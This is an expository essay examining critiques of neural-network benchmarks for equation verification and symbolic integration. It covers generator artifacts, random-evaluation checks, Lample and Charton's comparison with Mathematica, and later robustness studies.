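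Other patterns suggest that an equation is true. One example is sin²(x) + cos²(x) + 2 = 3. The generator almost certainly began with 1 + 2 = 3 and replaced the 1 with sin²(x) + cos²(x). Random edits would rarely produce that sum of squares, so finding it inside a longer expression suggests "true". The cue is weaker when the sum makes up a whole side, because a random edit can easily turn sin²(x) + cos²(x) = 1 into sin²(x) + cos²(x) = 4.

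The networks in these experiments could easily learn such cues, because their output depends on the dot product of the two sides' vectors. Suppose some entries of each vector are positive for an ordinary side and negative for a side that contains a function directly inside another. The products of these entries are negative when only one side has a nested function, which pushes the output towards "false", and positive otherwise, which pushes it towards "true". The network would therefore still classify sin(sin x) = sin(sin x) as true, since both sides are nested. This is close to Davis's rule of thumb, and it requires no knowledge of what a sine is.

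How far this could raise a score depends on how many equations contain a cue. If a share c of them do, the cue is right with probability q, and the network guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

c·q + (1 − c)/2.

If cues appear in 60% of the equations and are right 95% of the time, a network that follows them and guesses at random on the rest would score 77%. To reach 97% with cues that are right 99% of the time, it would need them in about 96% of the equations. Davis's two patterns are unlikely to be that common. But a network can learn many cues at once and combine them with some real knowledge of the functions, so even a modest contribution from shortcuts would make the 97% score hard to interpret.

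Davis infers all this from how the generator works, and hedges it with "likely" and "my guess." The critique gives no count of how often sin(sin x) occurs in true and in false equations, and Davis did not train a classifier on the cues. The printed samples are mixed evidence. The false equation sec(x + π) = −sec(sec x) fits the prediction. But another false equation, of depth 13, contains a disguised sin²(x) + cos²(x). It was made from the identity sin(π/2 − x) = cos x by several valid rewritings and one invalid edit, which put a secant around an expression equal to 1. So an embedded identity does not guarantee that an equation is true, at least in the deeper sets.

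### How to detect a shortcut

The simplest control is to train a model on symbol counts alone. Its input would show that an equation contains two sines, one x and three 2s, but not how they fit together. If it scored 80% on the 2018 test equations, where always giving the more common label scores about 50%, much of the networks' accuracy would not require understanding structure. Arabshahi and colleagues did not include such a model in their comparisons.

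A low score from a model that only counts symbols would not show that the dataset is free of giveaway patterns. The expressions sin(sin x) and sin(x) + sin(x) contain the same number of sines, so catching Davis's first cue requires a model that also counts which function sits directly inside which. Some success at counting is also legitimate, since an equation with a variable on only one side is usually false for good mathematical reasons. Hiding one side of each equation gives a cleaner test. Nobody can tell whether an equation is true from its left side alone, so a model that does better than always guessing the more common label must be using patterns left by how the equations were constructed.

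Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, used both kinds of control on a related task. Given two logical formulas A and B, a network had to decide whether A entails B, meaning that B is true whenever A is. The researchers first examined what simple sampling would produce, and found that "and" was the main connective of A in 35% of the true cases but only 20% of the false ones. For B, the figures were 13% and 33%. A model could therefore beat chance using only the main connective of one formula.

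They removed these differences by choosing formulas in fours, so that A₁ entails B₁ and A₂ entails B₂, but neither A entails the other's B. For example, "p" entails "p or q", and "neither p nor q" entails "not q", but both entailments fail if the conclusions are swapped. Every formula then appears once in a true case and once in a false one, so its length and symbols give no clue to the answer. One difference remained. On average, B contained 1.25 variables that were not in A in true cases, and 1.60 in false ones. On the main test set, the two models that ignored the order of symbols scored 51.4% and 57.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

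The same exchange would work for equations. Swapping the right sides of sin²(x) + cos²(x) = 1 and x + x = 2x gives two false equations made of the same parts. A network might still detect that the two sides of a swapped equation have little in common, so the controls would remain necessary.

Such checks have exposed problems elsewhere. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) removed the question from arithmetic word problems, leaving only the story, and found that existing systems still solved a large fraction of the problems.

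### Repairing the dataset

Davis proposes that the generator make a false equation by applying many valid steps and one invalid one. True and false equations would then be built through mostly the same steps, so an embedded identity would no longer indicate the label. The depth-13 sample suggests that the existing code sometimes does this already, when it randomly edits an equation that valid substitutions have lengthened. To deal with nested functions, Davis suggests either filtering them out or limiting the invalid step to changes that look plausible. Filtering is cruder because it also removes legitimate identities, such as the one with sin(sin x). Better axioms and a general form of substitution would improve coverage. They would also weaken the shortcuts by allowing more unusual-looking true equations.

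Later datasets include versions of these repairs. *Can Neural Networks Distinguish High-school Level Mathematical Concepts?* (2023) comes from the Data Science Chair, a research group at the University of Würzburg that criticizes earlier studies for "few axiomatic rules and even artifacts in the data." The group wrote a new generator, published as *Material for our IEEE ICDM 2023 paper*, with separate settings for the number of substitutions into axioms and the number of transformation steps. The group generally uses ten times as many transformation steps as substitutions.

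*E-Gen* (2025) addresses coverage with an e-graph, a data structure that stores many equivalent forms of an expression together. Its clusters contain 102 equivalent expressions on average, while an earlier dataset made with SymPy had only pairs. The clusters are still limited to expressions that the rewriting rules can produce, so this method would not make up for a distributive law missing from those rules.

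The false items in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) come close to Davis's proposal, though the task is to check statements written in a formal language. One of its test sets has 160 altered versions of 40 seed statements, alongside 40 versions that only rename variables. It also includes seven misprinted equations from a reference work, the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, with their corrected forms. Misprints are valuable here because no generator made them, so they don't contain the patterns a generator would leave.

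Wankerl, Pfister and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Axiomatic Mathematical Transformation Steps Using Tree-Structured Pointer Networks*, require a different kind of answer instead of changing the equations. Their network must name each axiom used to turn one expression into another and where it applies. Recognizing that an equation looks false doesn't help with this task.

### The complaint about filling in blanks

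Davis briefly dismisses equation completion, the other task in the 2018 paper, as neither mathematically meaningful nor useful, and suspects that the researchers chose it because it suits transformers. But Arabshahi and colleagues tested no transformers. Davis also wrongly describes the blank as a single missing symbol, when they removed whole parts of an equation's tree.

The judgement is also too sweeping. Finding the blank in tan(□) = 0.29 is solving an equation, which is a large part of school algebra. The criticism is fairer for blanks like the one in 4^tanh(0) = □ˣ, which the network can fill with 7⁰ or 8⁰ and where there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. In any case, completion gives little independent support to the verification scores, because the same trained networks ranked the candidate answers and any shortcut they had learned would affect the ranking too.

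### Does the ranking of networks survive?

A defender of the dataset can reply that comparisons between networks are still fair because every network saw the same flawed equations. Davis partly agrees, writing that if the aim is only to give network designs something to compete on, without regard to the underlying task, "then perhaps these flaws do not matter". But Davis worries about how readers will interpret the numbers, and cites 98.8%, from Mali and colleagues, as a figure that suggests great progress in symbolic reasoning. That figure is an accuracy on training equations. Their best result on the deeper test equations was 89.04%, so Davis made the claim being criticized look stronger than it was.

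Even the half that Davis grants depends on all the networks exploiting shortcuts to the same extent. Two networks could each be able to verify 60% of the equations but get different scores. A network that guesses on the remaining 40% would score 80%. One that finds a reliable cue in half of that remainder and guesses on the rest would score 90%, with no more mathematical skill. Tree networks might well have such an advantage, because a sum of squares within a longer expression forms a single branch of the tree.

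Results from Arabshahi, Lu and colleagues make this a practical concern. They tested their networks on held-out equations from the generator run that produced the training set, and then on equations from a new run with a different random seed and settings. Both test sets contained equations of depths 1 to 7.

| Network | Same run as training | New run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 79.48% | 79.24% |
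| Simple tree network | 89.45% | 72.41% |
| Tree-LSTM | 93.05% | 83.06% |
| Tree-SMU | 93.52% | 83.29% |

The simple tree network scored ten points higher than the plain LSTM on the first set and seven points lower on the second. The LSTM's score barely changed, so the new equations cannot have been harder for every design. The tree networks may have learned quirks of the first run, though the new settings also changed the mix of depths, which could affect some designs more than others. The researchers suggest that the Tree-LSTM is more likely than their own Tree-SMU to learn irrelevant artifacts, but these figures do not support that, because both networks' scores fell by about ten points.

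The broader finding, that a good tree network beats a plain LSTM, has held up better. The Tree-LSTM kept a lead of nearly four points on the new run. In the entailment experiment by Evans and colleagues, where symbol counts were almost useless, a Tree-LSTM scored 77.8% and an LSTM 68.3%, and the gap widened to 16 points on longer formulas. The Würzburg group also found tree-structured networks effective on its new data. No similar evidence supports the lead of a point or two of one tree design over another, and a small difference in how readily the designs pick up cues would be enough to produce it.

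## Does a task still test reasoning if a short program solves it?

Davis's third objection is that an ordinary program can check almost any equation of this kind by picking random numbers, computing both sides and comparing the results. This objection would apply even to a set of equations with perfect coverage and no giveaway patterns, so Davis doubts that equation verification is a useful testbed for AI.

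### Checking an equation with random numbers

The procedure, random evaluation, has four steps:

1. Choose a small tolerance, ε.
2. Choose a random value for each variable.
3. Compute both sides in floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers normally use for decimals.
4. If the results differ by more than ε, answer "false". Otherwise answer "true", or go back to step 2 for more certainty.

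Davis tries this on sin²(sin x) + cos²(sin x) = 1 at x = 1.6, and the left side comes to 1 with no error. Changing the second exponent to 3 gives a false equation, sin²(sin x) + cos³(sin x) = 1. Its left side is 0.8657 at the same x, so a check with any tolerance below 0.13 rejects it. Neither calculation uses a trigonometric identity.

For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits how often this can go wrong. Suppose P is a nonzero polynomial of degree d, and each variable gets a value drawn independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers. Then

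Pr[P = 0] ≤ d/|S|.

To test whether A = B, take P to be A − B. With one variable, the lemma holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so at most d values in S make it zero. With more variables, choose one, x, and let i be its highest power in P. The coefficient of xⁱ is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d − i in the other variables, so by the lemma for fewer variables it is zero with probability at most (d − i)/|S|. If it isn't zero, P becomes a polynomial of degree i in x alone, and a random x is a root with probability at most i/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

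Suppose a student expands (x + y)² as x² + xy + y². The correct middle term is 2xy, so the two sides differ by xy, which has degree 2. If x and y are random whole numbers from 0 to 999, the false equation passes only when at least one of them is 0, which happens with probability 1 − (999/1000)² = 0.001999, just under the lemma's bound of 0.002. Two independent tests both miss the mistake about four times in a million, and three all miss it about eight times in a billion. A true identity always passes if the arithmetic is exact, so the only possible error is accepting a false equation.

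Evaluating two polynomials at enough points can prove that they are equal. If (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 agree at x = 0, 1 and 2, they agree everywhere, because their difference has degree at most 2 and a nonzero polynomial of that degree has at most two roots.

### Where random evaluation fails

Most of the dataset's equations contain functions such as sine, for which the lemma gives no bound. Even so, a false equation between smooth functions usually holds only at isolated points, which a random decimal is unlikely to hit. Square roots are more troublesome because an equation such as √(x²) = x holds for every positive x but fails for every negative x.

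The same thing happens with one of the false equations that the generator labelled "correct":

½ + ½√(1 − sin²(2(π − x))) + cos²(x) = 1.

The square root equals |cos 2x|, and cos²(x) equals ½ + ½cos 2x, so the equation simplifies to |cos 2x| + cos 2x = 0. This holds whenever cos 2x is zero or negative, which is true for half of all values of x. Davis writes that if the two sides agree at one random point, the equation is "almost certainly true", but this one has an even chance of passing a single test and about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten.

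Richardson's theorem, which the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved in 1968, states that no program can correctly decide for every equation in a rich enough class of functions whether it is an identity. The class includes the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions, together with ordinary arithmetic and constants such as π. The equation |f(x)| + f(x) = 0 is an identity exactly when f is never positive, so a program that could verify all such equations could also determine whether any given f is ever positive. But sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, which makes it possible to build an f whose sign depends on whether some other equation has a whole-number solution, and no program can decide this for every such equation.

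The dataset's language can express |f| as (f²)^½, and Davis accepts that equation verification in this language is undecidable in the worst case. The equations in the dataset can still be trivial, because undecidability means only that no single method works for the whole infinite class. When f is cos 2x, for example, trying x = 0 is enough to decide the equation. The difficult cases need an f that encodes a difficult problem about whole numbers, and a few random edits to a textbook formula are very unlikely to produce one.

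Computer arithmetic causes more ordinary failures. Standard floating-point numbers keep about 16 significant digits, so if x is 10⁹ and y is 10⁻⁹, the computer rounds x + y to x. With a tolerance below 10⁻⁹, the program then wrongly accepts (x + y) − x = 0 and wrongly rejects (x + y) − x = y. Numbers can also overflow, or become too large to store, as in Davis's example of sin²(z) + cos²(z) = 1 with z = 10^(10^10). Overflow could occur even at the 2018 dataset's maximum depth of 4, in an equation like 0 × 10^(10^10) = 0. Near-identities such as 22π⁴ ≈ 2143 can also cause errors. The left side is about 2143.000003, so a program with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ would accept the false equation. Repeating the test would not help because the equation has no variables, but a smaller tolerance would.

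Some of these problems are easy to fix. Drawing values from a moderate range avoids most rounding errors. Zaremba and colleagues calculated with remainders after division by a large prime number, which prevents both rounding and overflow, though this works for polynomials and not sines. Random evaluation is reliable enough that researchers use it to mark models' answers. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025), a benchmark of symbolic problems such as integrals and limits, compares a model's answer with the reference answer at five random points, alongside a symbolic check. This allows it to accept e^(½(log x − 2 log 2)) where the reference answer is ½√x.

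Davis guesses that random evaluation is 99.9999% accurate on the dataset, and expects it to become less reliable as expressions grow more complex. Its accuracy would probably be lower when measured against the dataset's own labels, because the program would be marked wrong for rejecting mislabelled equations. But the objection holds even at a lower accuracy, since a program that got one equation in a hundred wrong would still beat the best network's 97.20%.

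### From an easy solution to a poor testbed

Davis does not set out the argument in full, but it seems to run as follows:

1. A short program verifies these equations almost perfectly.
2. The program does not reason about them.
3. If something can do well at a task without reasoning, then doing well at it is not evidence of reasoning.
4. So a high score is not evidence of reasoning, and the task is a poor testbed.

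The weak premise is the third, because it goes from what one system can do to what another system did. A pocket calculator can multiply 347 by 86 without understanding anything. A child who does it with pencil and paper still gives a teacher good evidence of knowing long multiplication, because the child has no calculator. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

P(high score | the system reasons) / P(high score | the system does not reason).

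An easy method weakens the evidence only if the system being tested could have used it.

The 2018 networks almost certainly could not use random evaluation. Davis also thinks it unlikely that they did, but adds that it would be difficult to be sure. The networks received x as a symbol and had no step for replacing it with a number. The best one had learned some values of the functions, but Arabshahi and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.047 on these, or a typical error of about 0.22, which is larger than the difference of 0.13 that exposes Davis's altered identity. The same design had also scored 95.18% without any numerical examples. A rough estimate of size may still have helped the best network reject equations with very unequal sides.

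The short program relies on evaluating functions precisely, so a network that can't do this faces a different problem. The network could still have solved that problem without reasoning, by using patterns left by the generator that give away the answer.

### What an easily solved task can still reveal

A task that is easy for a program may still be useful for studying how networks learn, which was the aim of Allamanis and colleagues. Learning may also help with a part of the problem that the program leaves open. Random evaluation can check a candidate formula but not suggest the next one to try, so Zaremba and colleagues added learned search strategies. Computer algebra researchers often divide the work in the same way. Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2025), in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, call guaranteed exactness the field's "unique selling point" and find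 that most studies use learning to guide exact algorithms instead of replacing them. One such algorithm divides space into regions, called cells, so that each given polynomial condition is either true everywhere in a cell or false everywhere in it. The order in which the algorithm processes the variables can change the number of cells. In one example with two variables, one order produces 13 cells and the other 89. A bad order wastes time but doesn't make the answer wrong, and nobody has an efficient method that always finds the best one.

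No short program solves this kind of test, but the test can still contain shortcuts. Shafiq and colleagues report that work before 2023 overlooked a bias in the most commonly used problems. Among those with three variables, one of the six possible variable orders was best far more often than the others.

Some researchers test reasoning with tasks that a short program can solve. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which N disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs. The player must move them all to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A program can do this by moving the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, moving the largest disk to the target peg, and then moving the N − 1 disks on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. The paper presents the puzzle as a good test because solving it requires breaking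 a problem into smaller ones and planning ahead.

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks, so listing them all mostly tests accurate execution once the method is known. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that, in a preliminary test, several models had very high accuracy when asked instead for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. This is weak evidence that they worked out the method, because the program is a standard textbook exercise and they may have recalled it. The same puzzle can test discovery, memory or execution, depending on what the model is asked to produce and what it has seen before.

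The same distinction matters for random evaluation. A system that came up with the idea on its own would arguably have reasoned very well, because it would have had to realise that a false equation usually holds at few points and that a random choice will probably miss them. Researchers were still publishing the basic result about polynomials in the late 1970s, so it can hardly be obvious. But the credit belongs to whoever devises the procedure. A program that merely runs it has done nothing comparable, even though its true-or-false answers would look the same.

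### When the system can run code

Many current language models can write and run Python while answering a question, so they can use random evaluation. This makes the argument's third premise much stronger for them. With Python available, a high score on equation verification may show only that a model can write, or remember, a few lines of code.

Code access can greatly change scores on harder tasks too. Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, tested twelve models on 329 problems. For each problem, the model had to produce an object that satisfies a set of conditions, such as a network of points and lines with no triangles, or report correctly that none exists. Each model attempted the problems once without tools and once with Python, including general-purpose solvers that search for ways to satisfy logical conditions.

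| Model | Without code (rank of 12) | With code (rank of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% (1st) | 80.9% (1st) |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% (2nd) | 66.6% (5th) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% (5th) | 77.5% (2nd) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% (joint 6th) | 36.5% (joint 10th) |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 18.5% (11th) | 70.5% (4th) |

The average gain was 28 points for the six frontier models and about 20 for all twelve. Sonnet gained so much partly because the researchers ran it without extended thinking, the extra reasoning that some models do before answering. Even so, the changes in rank show that the two conditions measure different things. With code, a model has to translate a description into constraints that a solver can process. This takes skill, and the translation differs across the 39 types of problem, whereas one short program handles nearly all of the equations in Davis's case. The number of attempts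 also matters, since cutting the limit from eight rounds of code to four lowered scores by up to 37 points.

The experiment also shows how little a yes-or-no answer can reveal. Without code, Sonnet was right about whether a solution existed in 72.0% of the problems, but always answering "yes" would have been right in 69.3%.

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) compared the answers and reasoning of seven models with and without Python, using competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. Code raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. When both final answers were correct, however, another language model acting as judge preferred the solution written without code slightly more often (52.4% to 47.6%). Solutions with code had fewer arithmetic errors but more unjustified steps. A typical fault was to check many cases by computer and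 treat the result as proof for every case.

The loss was modest, and for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose accuracy rose most, the judge preferred the solutions with code. On symbolic problems, Shalyt and colleagues found that code helped weaker models but not the strongest.

Random evaluation makes this mistake easy. Two formulas can agree at a few random points without being equal everywhere, as the |cos 2x| example shows. For polynomials, an answer could justify its confidence by using the Schwartz–Zippel lemma to bound the chance of error. An answer that presented the same code's output as a proof would get the same mark for its label, even though it misstated what the code had established.

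### Which claims the objection defeats

A task that a short program can solve can still show whether one network design learns better than another, provided that neither can run code. Both networks face the same task, and the program's success doesn't affect which of them learns it faster or more accurately. If both can run code, they may both score close to 100%, and the task would then no longer show which design learns better.

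If a system reliably labels equations of this kind, it can do that narrow part of mathematics, and so can Davis's program. But the program cannot simplify a formula, prove a theorem or explain why an identity holds, so even a perfect score is no evidence that a system can do those things without some further reason to think these abilities go along with labeling equations.

The objection does defeat the claim that a system can reason when the only evidence is its score, because that claim also requires showing that the system had no easier way to find the answers. For the 2018 networks, random evaluation can be ruled out fairly confidently, but reliance on giveaway patterns from the generator cannot. Davis's objection about shortcuts is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that those networks reasoned.

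## Does beating computer algebra at integration show mathematical skill?

Davis's objection that a few lines of code can do the task does not apply to symbolic integration, which means finding a formula whose derivative is a given formula. A program can usually check an answer easily by differentiating it with fixed rules and comparing the result with the original, but finding the answer is much harder. A full description of the Risch algorithm, the basis of modern integration software, takes more than 100 pages, and the main computer algebra systems do not implement all of it. Some simple formulas, such as e^(x²), have integrals that cannot be written with the usual functions. Guessing doesn't help much either, since the answer is a formula rather than a choice between "true" and "false".

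*Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019) trained a transformer to write integrals directly. On one set of problems, its first answer was right 98.4% of the time, compared with 84.0% for Mathematica. On its face, this is better evidence of mathematical skill than any equation verification score, but the strength of that evidence depends on where the problems came from.

### Three ways to make problems with answers

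The network needed tens of millions of formulas paired with their integrals. Lample and Charton built random expression trees with up to 15 operations, using x, small whole numbers, arithmetic and 15 functions such as the square root, sine and logarithm. They turned the expressions into pairs in three ways.

The forward method takes a random formula as the problem and has SymPy integrate it. For example, SymPy integrates arccos x to get x·arccos x − √(1 − x²). The method discards any formula that SymPy cannot integrate, so it never produces a problem that existing software cannot solve.

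The backward method takes a random formula as the answer and differentiates it to get the problem. Starting from x² tan x + x, it produces the problem x²(tan²x + 1) + 2x tan x + 1. The method is fast and always works, and SymPy cannot solve many of the problems it produces.

The third method uses integration by parts. If f and g are the derivatives of F and G, then

∫Fg dx = FG − ∫fG dx.

If F = x and G = −cos x, then fG is −cos x, whose integral is −sin x. If the collection already contains that pair, the program can add ∫x sin x dx = −x cos x + sin x without using integration software. Repeating the step leads to problems like x³ sin x, which the backward method would almost never produce because it would have to generate the integral, a formula with 15 operations, by chance.

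| Method | Training pairs | Average length of problem | Average length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 20 million | 18.9 symbols | 49.6 symbols |
| Backward | 40 million | 70.2 symbols | 21.3 symbols |
| By parts | 20 million | 17.5 symbols | 26.4 symbols |

This network reads and writes plain sequences of symbols, unlike the tree networks used for equation verification. Each operation comes before the things it applies to, so 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) becomes + 2 × 3 + 5 2, which needs no brackets.

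### The comparison with Mathematica

Lample and Charton compared the systems on 500 backward problems, since computer algebra had already solved every forward one. They also tested the systems on differential equations, which relate an unknown function to its derivatives. They again started from the solution to make these problems. For instance, differentiating y = c₁eˣ + c₂e⁻ˣ and eliminating the constants gives y″ − y = 0.

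| System | Integrals | First-order equations | Second-order equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matlab | 65.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Maple | 67.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Mathematica, 30-second limit | 84.0% | 77.2% | 61.6% |
| Network, beam size 1 | 98.4% | 81.2% | 40.8% |
| Network, beam size 10 | 99.6% | 94.0% | 73.2% |
| Network, beam size 50 | 99.6% | 97.0% | 81.0% |

The network writes an answer one symbol at a time, giving each possible next symbol a probability. With a beam size of 1, it takes the most probable symbol at each step and ends with a single answer. With a beam size of 50, it keeps the 50 most probable partial answers at each step and ends with up to 50 candidates. Lample and Charton check the candidates with SymPy and count a problem as solved if any of them is correct.

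Scores with wider beams therefore measure the network together with a checking program. This makes little difference for integrals, where the network's first answer alone beats Mathematica. But the network needs the wider beams to win on second-order equations, where it loses by about 21 points with only one answer. Mathematica's time limit matters much less. Three minutes per integral raised its score only to 84.6%, and solving every problem on which it still ran out of time would have raised it to 86.2%.

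One of the problems that Mathematica and Matlab failed to solve was

(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1).

The network correctly answered arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²). Mathematica can also find this answer if someone first rewrites the expression under the root as 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)². The network had in effect recognised a disguised pattern that Mathematica missed, which is the kind of ability Lample and Charton expected to help with integration.

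There is also some evidence that the network did more than imitate the software behind its training data. SymPy could integrate only about 30% of the backward test problems. A network trained only on forward pairs, which are integrals that SymPy had found, did worse overall but solved some problems that SymPy could not, including x²(tan²x + 1) + 2x tan x + 1.

### Training on one generator and testing on another

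Lample and Charton also tested each network on problems from the other generators. The table gives the scores with a beam size of 1, then with 50.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 93.6% / 96.2% | 10.9% / 17.2% | 85.6% / 88.9% |
| Backward | 18.9% / 27.5% | 98.4% / 99.7% | 42.9% / 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 41.6% / 56.1% | 98.2% / 99.7% | 96.8% / 99.5% |
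| All three | 89.1% / 94.3% | 98.1% / 99.7% | 97.2% / 99.7% |

The backward-trained network's scores on backward problems are identical to those in the paper's main results, so it is apparently the network that beat Mathematica. Yet it solved fewer than a fifth of the forward problems at the first attempt. It failed on x⁵ sin x, which a calculus student can solve by integrating by parts five times.

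Lample and Charton trace the failures to the lengths of the formulas. Integrating usually makes a formula shorter in backward data and longer in forward data, so a network that has learned one pattern does poorly on the other. They conclude that the apparent failure to generalise comes from how they generated the data, and that more varied data can fix it. The bottom row of the table supports this, since one network does well on all three kinds of problem.

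Their explanation implies that the backward-trained network relied on a regularity of its generator that does not hold for integration in general, and its 98.4% score did not reveal this. Mixing the training data also does not show whether the network would handle a fourth kind of problem. Barket, England and Gerhard (2023), in *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, doubt that mixing removes the overfitting and suggest that the network may simply have learned both sets of patterns.

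The test problems may also have resembled the training problems too closely. In a later update to *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*, Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues (2019) replaced every number with the same placeholder, ignored minus signs, and searched the training data for each test problem. By this measure, 24% of the by-parts problems, 35% of the forward ones and 75% of the backward ones were new. This overlap cannot explain the win over Mathematica. If 75% of the test problems in that comparison were new and all the network's mistakes were among them, it still solved about 98% of the new ones. A near-copy is not always easy, either. This measure treats 1/(x² + 1) and 1/(x² − 1) as the same problem, but the first integral is an arctangent and the second involves logarithms.

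### What the test left out

Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called the result impressive but the claim to outperform Mathematica "very much overstated". Part of the objection again concerns length. The function sin(sin(sin(sin x))) has five symbols, while its derivative,

cos(sin(sin(sin x))) · cos(sin(sin x)) · cos(sin x) · cos x,

has 17, and the gap widens quickly with more nesting. A backward test therefore consists mostly of long problems with short answers. Davis regards these as a niche that the makers of Mathematica had little reason to care about.

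The test also excludes special functions, which have standard names but cannot be written in terms of ordinary functions. For example, Mathematica integrates log(1 − x)/x as −Li₂(x), where Li₂ is a special function called the dilogarithm. The generators never produce such answers, and Lample and Charton counted any computer algebra answer containing a special function as a failure. Davis considers this most unfair for differential equations, where Mathematica was searching a much larger space of possible solutions than the network was.

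Davis's best-known example concerns simplification:

∫ (sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x))) dx.

The familiar identity, with e^(e^x) in place of x, reduces this complicated-looking integrand to 1, so the integral is x + c. Someone who misses the identity and tries to integrate the two terms separately will not make useful progress.

The backward method cannot produce this problem, because it would differentiate x and record the result as 1. Davis thought the forward method could produce it in principle, by an extremely unlikely accident. Even then, the problem would probably not have kept this form, because Lample and Charton simplified their random formulas, for example by replacing cos²(x) + sin²(x) with 1. François Charton told Davis that the system did no simplification before integrating and so could not have solved problems of this kind.

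Davis called this "easily fixed" and did not consider it a serious fault in the method. The system could run a simplifier first, and an "uglifier" that turns simple formulas into complicated equivalents could supply training examples. His criticism is that integration sometimes depends on simplification, which the test never measured.

Davis also objects that the comparison treats a failure to answer as no better than a wrong answer. A small change to a backward problem will usually produce a formula with no elementary integral (one built from the ordinary functions). The network always gives an answer, so it will return something wrong, while Mathematica will probably give up or run out of time. Every problem in the test had an elementary integral, so giving up was never the right response. Davis argues that Mathematica would win easily on random complicated formulas if wrong answers counted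 as worse than none.

A user could avoid most wrong answers by differentiating each one and comparing the result with the original function. Davis replies that this requires a powerful simplifier, since both formulas may be very complicated and no program can always decide whether they are equal. But this mainly makes it harder to confirm correct answers, since evaluating both formulas at random points can reject most wrong ones. The objection is therefore strong against the network alone but weaker if a checker is attached.

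Davis proposed a narrower claim, that the network beats Mathematica and Matlab at integrating enormously complex functions of the single variable x whose integrals are much smaller elementary functions, with no constants other than the whole numbers from −5 to 5. The limit on constants is a little too strict, because simplifying a random formula can create larger numbers, such as the 14 in the arcsine answer above. But the restriction to one variable is important, because the network almost certainly could not integrate 1/(x² + a²), a standard exercise whose answer is (1/a)·arctan(x/a).

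### Changed coefficients, sums and longer problems

Davis argued from how the test was built, without running the network. Welleck, West and colleagues tested the network itself in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (AAAI 2022). They used the released version trained on all three kinds of data, so their results do not depend on the weakness of a single generator. They counted how often the network's first answer was wrong and how often all of its top ten candidates were wrong. They did not count an answer as wrong if the checking program ran out of time.

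| Problems | First answer wrong | All ten candidates wrong |
|---|---|---|
| a·cos(bx), with a and b up to 100 | 28.2% | 20.7% |
| a·x⁴², with a up to 100 | 45.5% | 6.1% |
| A problem it had solved, times a whole number | 16.3% | 5.8% |
| Sum of two problems it had solved | 15.0% | 14.5% |
| Sum of four problems it had solved | 79.2% | 69.0% |
| Random problems with 1 to 15 operations, as in training | 1.6% | 0.4% |
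| Random problems with 35 operations | 59.2% | 49.0% |

The network correctly integrated 30 cos(39x), but for 17 cos(83x) it gave sin(83x)/17 instead of 17 sin(83x)/83, which has the same form but a different coefficient. Such mistakes are as much about arithmetic as about integration. For a·x⁴², the correct answer was usually among the ten candidates.

The failures on sums are more damaging. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so anyone who can integrate the parts can integrate the whole. Welleck and colleagues built their sums from short problems so that the sums stayed within the range of lengths in the network's training data. The network still got about one in seven sums of two wrong, and extra candidate answers hardly helped. Davis had predicted that some sums would be missing from the training data, because no generator adds a typical forward problem to a typical backward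 one. The network had not reliably learned the rule for sums, though a programmer could work around this by splitting sums before passing them to the network.

Welleck and colleagues also wrote a program that repeatedly alters problems and keeps the ones the network gets wrong. One of these problems was to integrate the constant −104, which gives −104x. The network returned x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which simplifies to −48x − 625. Because the program looks only for failures, its results cannot show how common such mistakes are.

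A user could not have detected the network's errors from its confidence. On simple formulas for which even 500 candidates included no correct answer, it gave its first answer an average probability of about 0.94. A better search for probable answers would not have helped much either, because in 92% of the forward problems where the first answer was wrong, the network rated that answer as more probable than the correct one.

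If arithmetic causes many of the failures with coefficients, a system that leaves the arithmetic to ordinary software should fail less often. *AlphaIntegrator* (Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev, 2024) describes such a system. Its transformer only picks the next step, such as a substitution, and the part of the formula to apply it to. A symbolic program then carries out the step or rejects it as invalid. With five candidates per step, the system failed on none of the cosine problems and 0.2% of the sine problems, compared with about 20% of each for the older network with ten candidates. The comparison somewhat favors the new system, because its coefficients went up to only 50, while the older figures match those Welleck and colleagues got with coefficients up to 100. Tangents remained difficult, with a failure rate of 14.1% for the new system and 17.4% for the older one.

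### The winner depends on the problems

While testing a new network in *Func-JEPA* (November 2026), Moreno Arcas reran the 2019 network and compared it with SymPy on several sets of integrals.

| Problems | 2019 network | SymPy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 functions from families such as polynomials, sums of sines and cosines, and rational functions | 68.7% | 99.3% |
| 30 hard integrals that need substitution or integration by parts | 90.0% | 100% |
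| Derivatives of random formulas with 6 to 8 operations | 99.3% | 71.8% |

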